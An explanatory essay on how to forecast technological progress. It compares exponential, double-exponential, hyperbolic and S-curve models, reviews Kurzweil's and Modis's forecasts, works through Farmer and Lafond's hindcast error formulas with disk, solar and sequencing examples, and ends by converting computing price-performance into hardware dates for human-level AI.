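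Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, measured links of this kind across about 650 fields, using American patents from 1836 to 2017. Patenting in a field tended to grow faster if the fields it cited were growing fast. When they shuffled the citations at random, the correlation almost disappeared. Forecasts that used the links were on average 20% better than forecasts that treated each field separately.

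In an example from their model, research effort grows 2% a year in one field and 5% in another. If neither field uses the other's knowledge, knowledge in each grows at the same rate as its research effort. If each draws equally on knowledge from both, knowledge grows 2.75% a year in the first field and 4.25% in the second. Doubling the first field's growth in effort to 4% then raises the second field's knowledge growth to 4.75%, even though its own effort still grows at 5%.

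These results support Kurzweil's idea that technologies contribute to one another's progress, but they also mean that linked fields aren't separate confirmations of it. The results concern the number of patents, which can grow quickly in a field where performance hardly improves. The links are also uneven, since Kim and Magee (2017), in *Dynamic patterns of knowledge flows across technological domains*, traced citations among 29 technologies and found that knowledge flows increased mostly between those already linked.

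### Telling a general law from a shared input

Cheap chips cannot be the only cause of exponential improvement, because it was not rare before chips existed. Amaya and Magee summarise earlier work on 14 measures of information and energy technology, all of which improved exponentially for more than a century. The rates ranged from 3% to 35% a year, and energy technologies improved more slowly than information technologies. Exponential improvement is therefore widespread, but very fast improvement is much less common.

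The slowdown in chips offers another test of whether chips drive the other curves. If they do, the fields that depend on chips most should slow as well, perhaps after a few years, while the others carry on. To check this, researchers would need to know how much of each field's progress comes from chips. They could split each trend into its causes, as Moore did in 1975. For sequencing, they could recalculate the cost of a genome with the prices of sensors and computers held fixed. If most of the fall in cost remained, the sequencing curve would count as evidence largely separate from the chip trend.

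A general law should also predict how fast a field will improve before anyone looks at its record. Basnet and Magee's 2016 model is the most developed attempt. It assumes that inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, so the common stock of ideas grows exponentially at a rate K. The rate in any one field is then:

improvement rate = K × A / d

A is the power in the field's scaling law, and d is again the number of parts that a typical change affects. If K were 10% a year, a field with A = 2 and d = 1 would improve 20% a year, and one with A = 1 and d = 5 only 2%. The same law could therefore explain rates of improvement as different as those of chips and maize.

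Basnet and Magee's word counts test only the role of d, and only for technologies that had improved. A fuller test would measure both A and d in advance and include fields such as nuclear power and drug development, where costs rose.

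## Deciding whether a curve is exponential, faster or levelling off

A curve is faster than exponential if its growth rate keeps rising, and it is levelling off if the rate falls towards zero. Among theories of technological change, Basnet and Magee's model gives each field a constant rate, and therefore exponential growth, while Kurzweil expects rates to rise and Modis expects them to fall.

Few series are long enough for the obvious test, which is to compare growth in their two halves. Suppose a technology improves at an average log rate of 0.35 a year (doubling every two years) and random events move each year's rate up or down by about 0.15. Twenty years of data give the average to within about 0.03, but the difference between the two halves only to within about 0.07. A fall from 0.35 to 0.30 would be too small to detect, yet over the next 20 years it would cut the total rise from 1,100-fold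 to 400-fold.

### Kurzweil's equations

The model in the 2001 essay by Kurzweil has two main quantities. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to power:

V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which W grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. W therefore grows in proportion to its own size, so the model produces an ordinary exponential trend.

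Kurzweil's data showed computing speeding up, with the doubling time falling from three years early in the twentieth century to about one year at its end. To explain this, he added spending on computation, which itself grows exponentially at a rate k. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to spending × power:

dW/dt = a × e^(kt) × W

W = W₀ × exp[(a/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

W₀ is the initial knowledge and a is the initial growth rate. After t years the growth rate is a × e^(kt), so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential.

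The solution printed in the essay is a different curve. It reads V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), and multiplying the two exponents gives Cb raised to a constant times t². On that curve the growth rate rises by the same amount every year, not by the same percentage. The slip doesn't affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because he made them with a separate formula fitted to his data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

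This curve is a true double exponential, with a doubling time that falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book of that year, also gives a double exponential as the solution.

### The assumption that carries the result

Everything depends on knowledge growing in proportion to exactly the first power of W. Leave spending aside for a moment and let the power be p:

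dW/dt = c × W^p

If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is below 1, each advance helps the next one by less, and the growth rate falls. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises so fast that W becomes infinite on a definite date. Small differences matter a great deal, as the following figures show for a technology that starts at a log rate of 0.35:

| p | Rise after 10 years | Rise after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
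| 0.9 | 20-fold | 200-fold |
| 1 | 33-fold | 1,100-fold |
| 1.1 | 74-fold | 170,000-fold |

With p at 1.1, the formula reaches infinity after 29 years.

Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. In the appendix, he acknowledges that any power above 1 leads to infinity. He rejects that outcome because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matches his data. He also derives the double exponential a second way, by assuming that the value of knowledge, like that of a network, grows in proportion to W × ln W.

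The history of chips suggests a power below 1. Bloom and colleagues found that chip density grew at about the same rate for 45 years while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Density rose roughly six-million-fold in that time. For the growth rate to stay level, W^(1 − p) must also have risen 18-fold, which makes p about 0.8. This estimate is rough because it uses density as a stand-in for knowledge and the number of researchers as a stand-in for spending.

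If p is below 1, exponentially growing spending produces only ordinary exponential growth, at a long-run rate of k/(1 − p). For example, with p at 0.8, spending that grows at a log rate of 0.07 sustains growth at 0.35. Kurzweil's double exponential therefore requires both rising budgets and research that gets no harder as a technology advances.

### How the double exponential has done since 2001

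*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that anyone who used a plain exponential to forecast computing a decade ahead would have been wrong throughout the past century. A reader asked in reply how well the accelerating curve predicts data its author had not yet seen.

Kurzweil's 2001 formula implies that a dollar should have bought about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. His 2024 book reports an 11,200-fold rise, about 20 times less. Choosing different machines for 2005 or 2023 might change the reported rise by a factor of a few, but probably not by a factor of 20.

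Under the formula, the doubling time should have fallen from about 14 months in 2005 to 11 months in 2023. It actually averaged 16 months, which the formula gives for about 1991. Computing kept improving exponentially and very fast after 2005, but the acceleration built into Kurzweil's model did not continue. He now describes the chart as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale.

### Six long series that sped up

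In 2011 Nagy and colleagues tested whether growth was exponential in Koh and Magee's data for storage, bandwidth and calculation. The data included two measures of each, performance and performance per dollar, and five of the six series went back to the nineteenth century.

Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms. This method assumes that the trend is straight and that each point's distance from it is independent of its neighbours'. Neither held. A technology that is ahead of its trend one year tends to be ahead the next year too, so ten such points carry less information than ten independent ones. Nagy and colleagues allowed for this and fitted a more flexible curve:

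y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The constants α and β set the level and speed, and λ sets the shape. The curve is exponential when λ is zero, slower than exponential when λ is positive and faster when λ is negative. This is the same family of curves as before, with λ equal to 1 − p.

λ was negative in all six series, by more than chance could explain, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 0.8 for chips, because their curves have no separate term for research effort, and growing effort can speed up a trend even while the research gets harder.

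On a curve with negative λ, called a hyperbola, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year. If λ is −0.05, the doubling time falls by about 0.035 years annually, so a doubling time of 3.5 years would reach zero in about a century, when the formula gives infinite performance. No technology can do that, so a trend that follows this curve must change before then. Nagy and colleagues calculated these dates for their series but found the uncertainties much too large for the dates to be meaningful.

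### Choosing between curves that all fit

Rejecting one shape for a curve doesn't show that another is correct. Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a two-piece exponential, which grows at one steady rate until some date and at another afterwards.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, because it can bend to follow accidents. Statisticians therefore charge a penalty for each adjustable number, or parameter. Nagy and colleagues preferred the Bayesian information criterion, in which the lowest score wins:

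BIC = number of parameters × ln(number of data points) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The likelihood measures how probable the data would be if the curve were right. With 30 data points, each extra parameter adds a penalty of 3.4 to the score, so it is worth including only if it makes the data at least 5.5 times as probable.

The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. But the differences were much too small to rank the three models. Nagy and colleagues did not rule out that the double exponential, which came last, might predict best.

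The three curves lie almost on top of one another over the period with data and then separate. An invented example shows by how much. Suppose that a technology's doubling time is now two years and has lately been shrinking by 0.035 years annually. A two-piece exponential whose last break is in the past simply continues at today's rate. The other two start at the same rate and with the same acceleration:

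| Shape | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-piece exponential | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Double exponential | 44-fold | 4,000-fold | 10¹² |
| Hyperbola | 45-fold | 5,100-fold | 8 × 10¹⁷ |

Whether a curve is exponential, faster or levelling off hardly matters for a ten-year forecast, because other errors are likely to be larger, but it is the most important factor in a fifty-year forecast.

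### Choosing segments after seeing the data

Jurvetson warned Nagy and colleagues that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". Anyone who thinks a trend has changed pace will be tempted to select segments, drawing one line before the change and another after it.

Someone who picks the date where a noisy curve seems to bend has in effect tested every possible date and kept the most convincing one. If tests at ten dates were independent and each had a 5% chance of finding a false break, the chance of finding at least one would be about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

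Nagy and colleagues used a computer to find the date that made the data most probable. They required the two lines to meet at that date and counted it as a parameter in the penalty. They did not interpret these dates as technological revolutions. They also expected two-piece curves to forecast badly, because a model that allows one unexplained break gives no reason to rule out another.

A break in a curve is more believable if evidence other than the curve itself supports its date, as the arrival of cellular networks does for the jump in wireless throughput around 1979. Recent accelerations in AI are likewise more believable if they have such evidence.

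### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

The standard S-curve is the logistic, in which growth is proportional both to what a process has already achieved and to what remains:

X = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, r is the log rate in the early phase and t₀ is the midpoint, when X is half of M. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − X/M).

Take a quantity with an early rate of 0.35 that now stands at 10% of its ceiling. The table compares it with an exponential that starts at the same level and keeps growing at 0.35:

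| Years from now | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 5 | 3.9-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 10 | 7.9-fold | 33-fold |
| 20 | 9.9-fold | 1,100-fold |

A forecaster with only the past ten years of data could not have predicted this. Over those years the S-curve rose 30-fold, while an exponential would have risen 33-fold, a difference of 0.01 in the average yearly growth rate.

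The ceiling is hard to estimate from past data because its only visible effect is to slow growth, and at first it does so very little. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 0.315. If the ceiling were twice as high, the same quantity would be at 5% and the rate would be 0.333. Ordinary yearly fluctuations easily hide a gap that small. At the midpoint, the growth rate has fallen to half its early value, which is much easier to notice.

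Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure how uncertain such fits are. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives a typical result: if the data cover half the curve and each point is uncertain by 10%, the estimated ceiling is uncertain by 20% at 95% confidence. For a curve only 23% complete, he elsewhere puts the uncertainty at up to 75%, at only 90% confidence, so the ceiling could be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to 1.75 times it.

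Those figures assume that the process really is logistic. If it isn't, there may be no ceiling to find.

According to Modis, fitting programs also tend to put the ceiling too low and too early. He compensates by running several fits that weight recent data differently and keeping the one with the highest ceiling "within reason". Even so, one of his forecasts for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. S-curves can therefore mislead forecasters as easily as exponentials can, because a trend may continue long after the fitted curve levels off.

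### Modis's case that every trend levels off

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that every exponential in natural growth is the beginning of an S-curve, and that a trend is already about a tenth of the way to its ceiling by the time it seriously affects society. He bases this on examples such as oil and world population, and on an analogy with living things, which remain vulnerable until they reach about 10% of their final size. If he is right, a trend that people have begun to notice will grow only about another seven- to fourteenfold.

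Some S-curve forecasts have been accurate. Modis fitted an S-curve to American deaths from AIDS up to 1988, when some forecasters expected a catastrophe. The curve had a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths, to be reached in the 1990s, and the actual figures up to 1995 followed it closely.

His forecasts for technology and the economy have done worse:

- **Transistors.** Modis expected the number on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold from its 2012 level. Intel's Poulson chip, which he cited as a sign of the slowdown, had 3.1 billion. Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion ten years later, which is 26 times as many, though it is a larger chip of a different type.
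- **Internet users.** Outside the United States and the European Union, he expected the share of people online to reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years and then stay flat for some time. In his 2024 book Kurzweil notes that social media and smartphones connect a majority of the world's population. That is possible only if well over 40% of people in those other countries are online.
- **American GDP.** Modis expected growth to slow progressively from 2013. It has averaged more than 2% a year since then, which is faster than in the decade before.

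The contrast with AIDS makes sense. Modis himself says a logistic needs a well-defined "species" that multiplies and a limited niche for it to fill. An infection spreading through a population at risk fits that description, but it is much less clear what the niche would be for the price-performance of computing, or how anyone could measure its size in advance.

Modis is surely right that no physical quantity can grow exponentially for ever. Kurzweil agrees, but thinks computing won't reach its limits this century. Because nobody knows where the limit is, knowing that one exists doesn't help to forecast the next 20 years.

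### Whether successive S-curves add up to an exponential

Kurzweil also accepts that each single method follows an S-curve. In reply to Lanier's criticism, he said he still expects the overall trend to continue because the pressure to find another method increases as the limits of the current one become apparent.

One of Modis's examples supports him. American oil production fitted an S-curve closely, and yearly output would have kept falling if it had stayed on that curve. Instead, fracking opened up new deposits, and output has more than doubled since 2010.

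But pressure can't guarantee that the next method will multiply performance by as much as the last one did. If each new method only adds the same amount as the one before, performance rises in a straight line on an ordinary chart. Adding 100 doubles performance when it starts at 100, but raises it by only 20% when it starts at 500.

Kurzweil's reply also risks explaining any outcome, since the appearance of a successor confirms the pattern but its absence may only mean that it is still on its way. When Lanier raised transport, Kurzweil agreed that it was resting at the top of an S-curve. He said there was little pressure for a new method because communication was meeting most of the needs that travel used to meet. The yearly number of airline passengers has since more than doubled, so demand for travel evidently remained strong, yet airliners are no faster.

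To test the reply, a forecaster has to say beforehand which method will take over, by when, and how far it will carry the trend. Kurzweil gave the first two in 2001, when he wrote that flat circuits would reach their limits in 10 to 15 years and that three-dimensional computing would come next. That shift has happened in flash memory but not in processors. Price-performance kept doubling every 16 months anyway, but largely because graphics chips do many calculations in parallel, not because of the method he had named. The growth rate also did not rise as his formula required.

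Modis counters that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve and levels off with it. He says that the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter towards either end, so their length shows how much growth is left. But a small curve that lasts 30% as long as the longest could mean that the whole process is either 13% or 87% complete, so a forecaster needs to know already which side of the middle they are on.

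Modis applied the idea to Microsoft's operating systems. Windows XP had gone longest without a successor, and the next two versions were each on course to last a little over half as long. He concluded that the technology was 69% to 80% exhausted and would reach its end in the late 2020s. Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP.

The price of computing in 2030 should help distinguish between the remaining possibilities. If price-performance doubles every two years, as some recent estimates suggest, a dollar will buy about 11 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2023. Doubling every 16 months would make it 38 times as much, and Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives 260 times. If the result is close to 38, the long trend will have continued for another seven years without speeding up.

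## Working out how far ahead a trend can be projected

A forecast that a dollar will buy 38 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2023 is hard to use without some idea of how far off it could be. A forecaster can estimate this from past trends by picking an earlier date, extending a trend using only the data available then, and comparing the result with what followed. Farmer and Lafond ran thousands of these tests, called hindcasts, on their 53 improving technologies and worked out a formula for the size of the errors.

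### Starting from the latest cost

The usual way to extend a trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the cost and read future values off the line. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead, in which each year's cost starts from wherever the last one ended:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

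The drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, and the volatility, K, is the typical size of the shocks. The cost has no tendency to return to its earlier trend line, so the effect of a good or bad year lasts.

Suppose that a cost has been falling 10% a year but is now 30% above its fitted line. Extending the line gives a drop of 31% next year, because the cost has to return to trend at once. The random walk gives a drop of 10%. Nagy and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted a line to the cost of electricity from home solar panels between 1977 and 2009. Costs had recently risen, partly because materials had become more expensive, so their forecast began with a sudden fall that nobody had reason to expect within a year.

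The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods. That makes sense for technology, because a manufacturer that finds a cheaper process keeps using it.

The estimated drift is the change in log cost from the first year to the last, divided by the number of years. An unusual price in either of those years therefore distorts the forecast. Prices in the years between affect only the estimate of K.

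### The error formula

For this method, the expected squared error is:

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The error is the difference between the natural logarithms of the forecast cost and the actual cost. K is the volatility estimated from past data, m is the number of past yearly changes used, and τ (tau) is the number of years ahead.

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The τ²/m comes from estimating the drift from m noisy changes, which leaves some error that recurs in every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. The fraction allows for uncertainty about K. It doubles the squared error when m is 5 but adds only 7% when m is 30.

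For transistors, the drift is −0.50 and K is 0.24. With 30 past changes, a forecast for ten years ahead has an expected squared error of:

0.24² × 29/27 × (10 + 100/30) ≈ 0.82

The square root is 0.91, and e^0.91 is about 2.5, so the actual cost should be within a factor of 2.5 of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. About 95% of the time, it should be within the square of that factor, or roughly 6.

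Dividing the logarithmic error by the size of the drift gives the error in the predicted date. For transistors, this is 0.91 / 0.50, or 1.8 years, so a forecast that the cost will reach a certain level in ten years could easily be two years early or late.

| Technology | Drift | K | Past changes | Years ahead | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 30 | 10 | 2.5-fold | 1.8 years |
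| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 30 | 30 | 7-fold | 3.9 years |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 33 | 10 | 1.7-fold | 5.6 years |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 12 | 10 | 50-fold | 4.7 years |

Forecasts for solar panels have the smallest error in cost but the largest error in date, because a slow trend takes years to make up for a modest shock.

Technologies that improve faster usually have higher volatility, K. Across the 53 technologies, the fitted line is K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly improvement, and it accounts for 87% of the variation in K. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. Either way, a steep curve doesn't make it much easier to forecast a date. Transistors were an exception, with a K of 0.24 where the line predicts 0.40.

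The date at which a trend line crosses some level is also only the middle of a range. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar panels that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. If the price of solar panels fell at a log rate of 0.10 a year, it would match the rival's price in ln 3 / 0.10, or about 11 years. But the chance that solar panels would be cheaper by then was only 50%.

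### What the hindcasts showed

Farmer and Lafond deliberately made forecasting hard by using only six years of costs (m = 5) to forecast every later year in the series, up to 20 years ahead. They then moved forward a year and started again, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. They divided each error by the K estimated at the time so that they could pool technologies as different as milk and DRAM.

The errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The likely reason is that the shocks are not independent, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. To allow for this autocorrelation, the corrected formula replaces the bracket (τ + τ²/m) with:

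[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

Here θ is the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next year's change. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every forecast distance. For long forecasts from long records, this value multiplies the expected squared error by about 1.9. The typical error for transistors rises from 2.5-fold to 3.4-fold at ten years, and from 7-fold to 14-fold at thirty. For sequencing, it rises from 50-fold to nearly 190-fold, although the correction is less exact for short records.

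With this correction, the spread of the errors also closely matched the theory. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ to fit the same errors. When they estimated θ directly from each series, the average was only about 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small. The higher fitted value may be making up for other sources of forecast error, such as changes in the trend itself. Still, θ was the only number they adjusted, and a single value worked for forecasts from 3 to 20 years ahead.

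The 6,391 forecasts overlap, so they amount to fewer separate tests. A forecast made in 1990 shares most of its data with one made in 1991, and long series contribute far more forecasts than short ones. To account for the overlap, the researchers simulated thousands of data sets with the same structure and checked whether the real errors were unusual by comparison. They also found that progress more than about 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

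The corrected formula can give an error band for the 2030 computing forecast. If price-performance is as volatile as transistor costs were and the forecaster has 40 past changes to work with, the typical error over seven years is a factor of about 2.6. The 38-fold forecast therefore has a band from about 15-fold to nearly 100-fold. An 11-fold rise, from doubling every two years, would be only 1.3 typical errors below the forecast, which is weak evidence that the long trend has slowed. The 260-fold rise from Kurzweil's 2001 formula would be two typical errors above it.

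### Two forecasts from 2013

Sequencing a genome cost about $5,000 in 2013. Extending the trend for nine years at a log rate of 0.84 gives about $2.60 for 2022. The actual cost was $525, about 200 times higher. The trend line reached $525 in 2016, about six years too early.

Without the correction for autocorrelation, the typical error over nine years is a factor of 38. The actual cost was about one and a half typical errors above the forecast, which is not unusual. But the 95% band runs from a fifth of a cent to about $3,800, so the forecast was compatible with almost anything from free sequencing to hardly any progress. The band is so wide because the yearly falls in cost had ranged from small to about twentyfold.

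The forecast for solar panels did better. Farmer and Lafond started from $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their drift implies about $0.30 for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 price at $0.26. Adjusting for inflation widens the gap slightly, but the gap is still well within the typical error. Baumgärtner and Farmer also report that forecasts of renewable costs made with this method have mostly stayed within their 95% bands.

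### Whether production figures improve the forecast

Nagy and colleagues tested six proposed laws of how costs change on 62 technologies, fitting each law to past data and scoring its forecasts against later data. Wright's law, which links cost to cumulative production, forecast best, and a simple trend over time was close behind. A law based only on the current year's output did worse over short periods. Another, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted the past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

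Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. For home solar electricity, the time trend gave 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grew from a factor of 2 to a factor of about 5 over those ten years.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison using random walks and 51 technologies. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though it had the large advantage of using actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

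Their explanation is that cumulative production is too smooth to add much information, because a bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. If yearly production grows at a log rate of 0.10 with a volatility of 0.10, their formula gives a volatility of only about 0.02 for the growth of cumulative production, so the total grows at an almost constant rate. For solar panels, the two methods gave log rates of 0.1209 and 0.1213.

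Forecasts from the time trend and from Wright's law should diverge once production stops growing exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at current rates, so growth must slow before then. Using the time trend, they project that solar electricity will cost $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Using Wright's law, they project $12 to $15 under plausible plans for cutting emissions.

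### Splitting a cost into parts

A single trend can also combine parts that change at different rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of equipment from the other costs of building a solar or wind farm, such as installation and permits. For solar power, both have fallen about 12% a year. Wind turbine costs have fallen 4% a year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen in nearly three decades, probably because bigger turbines are harder to install.

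Suppose half of a cost falls 4% a year and the other half stays the same. The total falls 2% in the first year, but after 25 years it is falling only about 1% a year, because the fixed half now makes up most of it. Using this reasoning, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and to level off at about $35, whereas an exponential fitted to the total cost would keep falling towards zero.

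### Hard disks after 2010

Hard disks had one of the best growth records of any technology. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* reports that a square inch of disk held 2,000 bits in 1956 and 100 billion about half a century later. When Grochowski (2003) described the trend, density was doubling every year.

Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, projected the trend to 2020. According to *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), they forecast that a small two-disk drive would hold more than 14 terabytes and cost about $40, but The Register (2014) gives their forecast as more than 40 terabytes. In 2020 such drives actually held about 2 terabytes.

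Digital-preservation specialist David Rosenthal reports on DSHR's Blog (2016) that the cost of storage had fallen 30% to 40% a year for thirty years. The decline began to slow in 2010, before the floods in Thailand. By 2014, he writes, storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. Four years of 40% falls would have cut the cost nearly eightfold, so disks had hardly become cheaper at all.

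With Farmer and Lafond's figures for hard disks (a drift of −0.58, a K of 0.32 and 19 past changes), the corrected formula gives a typical error of 2.6-fold after four years. A sevenfold miss is about two typical errors, which should happen in roughly one forecast in twenty. The formula therefore allowed for a break of this size, but nobody could have used it to predict one.

A forecast based on a long record is slow to reflect a break in the trend. If costs stay flat for four years, a forecaster who uses the last 19 annual changes still expects them to fall 37% a year, while one who uses the last five expects a fall of 11%. The shorter record would have worked better for disks, but across all the hindcasts longer records gave smaller errors.

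People inside the industry were too optimistic as well. In 2008 the manufacturer Seagate planned to switch in 2009 to a new method that heats the disk with a laser so that it can hold smaller magnetic spots. The switch took well over a decade longer. Density was growing about 15% a year when Leopold (2014) reported that the new methods could bring 100-terabyte drives by 2025. Density then stayed near 1.1 trillion bits per square inch for several years (Tom's Hardware, 2021), although drives held more because manufacturers fitted extra disks.

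Blocks and Files' *Seagate HAMRs out production deal for 44TB Mozaic4+ drives with hyperscaler* (2026) reports that two very large cloud companies now have 44-terabyte drives using the laser method in production. AnandTech's *Seagate's Roadmap* reports that Seagate aimed to reach 50 terabytes by 2026, but TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027* reports that the company now expects to sell such drives in late 2027.

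Breaks can also speed up a trend. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching cargo into space has fallen faster since about 2010. It forecasts that the cost will fall from $3,800 per kilogram to $300 by 2040 if the amount launched keeps growing as it has since then. That forecast depends heavily on the new pace continuing.

### Trend models against experts

Asking specialists is the main alternative to extending a trend. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies, using forecasts of 2019 costs made at various dates. The trend models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. Both approaches underestimated progress for almost every technology.

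Six technologies in one industry over one period are a small test, since the same policies and markets affected them all. One of the researchers is quoted making this point in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. But the overconfidence also appears outside energy. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note that reviews of past expert forecasts often find the actual values outside the stated ranges.

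Large computer models of the energy system have made similar mistakes. Altiorem's *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* says that their projections from 2010 to 2020 had solar costs falling 2.6% a year, when the actual fall was about 15%. Over ten years, those rates compound to falls of 23% and 80%. Many of the models assumed a minimum cost, and real prices then fell below it. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that newer projections are much closer to the trend, and they trace most of the remaining gap for solar to outdated starting costs.

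Experts are sometimes too optimistic as well. Farmer and Lafond point out that American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The disk makers' roadmaps were also too ambitious.

For a technology with little price history, specialists may be the only source of information. They seem to do better when asked about the design than about the price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex each component is and how much it needs customising, and researchers then project costs from the records of similar technologies. In tests on solar and wind power, 83% to 100% of the projected ranges overlapped actual costs.

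### Forecasts outside the tested range

Farmer and Lafond based the formula on technologies that had improved and left out the 13 that showed no clear improvement, so we can't tell from the hindcasts how often a promising new technology fails to become cheaper. Someone who picks a technology because its curve looks good faces a larger risk of disappointment than the formula implies.

The error formula also assumes that the forecaster has chosen a reasonable model. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, finds that defensible models can give very different projections even with the same learning rate. For example, one model may assume that experience in any country lowers costs everywhere, while another may assume that much of that experience stays local. The formula covers random shocks and uncertain estimates within a single model,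 so it leaves out the differences between models.

Few of the cost series are long enough to test forecasts more than 20 years ahead. Including every possible forecast, up to 73 years ahead, hardly changed the results, but the longest forecasts come from a handful of products, especially milk. The 30-year error estimate for transistors is therefore itself an extrapolation.

All the hindcasts concern unit costs, such as the cost of a watt of solar capacity or a litre of milk. The same arithmetic works for any quantity with a yearly record, including test scores. But a forecaster who applies it to a new kind of quantity has to estimate drift and volatility from a short history, without thousands of past forecasts to check whether the resulting band is wide enough.

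## Turning cheaper computing into a date for human-level AI

A forecast of the price of computing gives no date for human-level AI until someone says how much computing such an AI needs. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil took the figure from the human brain by multiplying three numbers:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

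That is 20,000 trillion calculations per second. He then used his curve to find when $1,000 would buy this much computing power, and got about 2023. His arithmetic is right, since his formula gives late 2023. On the same curve, a brain's worth of computing power costs one cent in about 2037, and $1,000 buys as much computing power as all human brains combined in about 2049.

These dates concern hardware only. Kurzweil made a separate forecast of human-level AI by 2029 because he thought the software would also have to be ready.

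### What $1,000 buys

A processor can do more calculations per second when each number has fewer binary digits, or bits. The brain estimate doesn't specify how many bits to use, so the forecast for 2023 has several possible answers.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures chips in bit-operations, which are calculations multiplied by the bits in each number. The average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Dividing by the number of bits gives a rough count of calculations. The column for 2026 assumes that Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year continued, and so does the last column:

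| Bits per number | Early 2023 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 (projected) | Year $1,000 buys a brain's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 35 trillion | 88 trillion | 130 trillion | 2039 |
| 8 | 70 trillion | 175 trillion | 260 trillion | 2037 |
| 4 | – | 350 trillion | 520 trillion | 2036 |

The middle columns show how many calculations per second $1,000 buys, a number that has to reach 20,000 trillion. For 8-bit calculations, the forecast was nearly 300 times too high in early 2023 and is still nearly 80 times too high.

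The gap is much wider at 32 bits, a common format outside AI. Nvidia's H100, the best-selling AI chip of 2023, cost about $30,000 and did 67 trillion 32-bit calculations per second. That is about 2 trillion per second for $1,000, which is 9,000 times too few. Nvidia's best gaming card did about 50 trillion per second for $1,000 at the same precision, so the size of the gap also depends on the product chosen.

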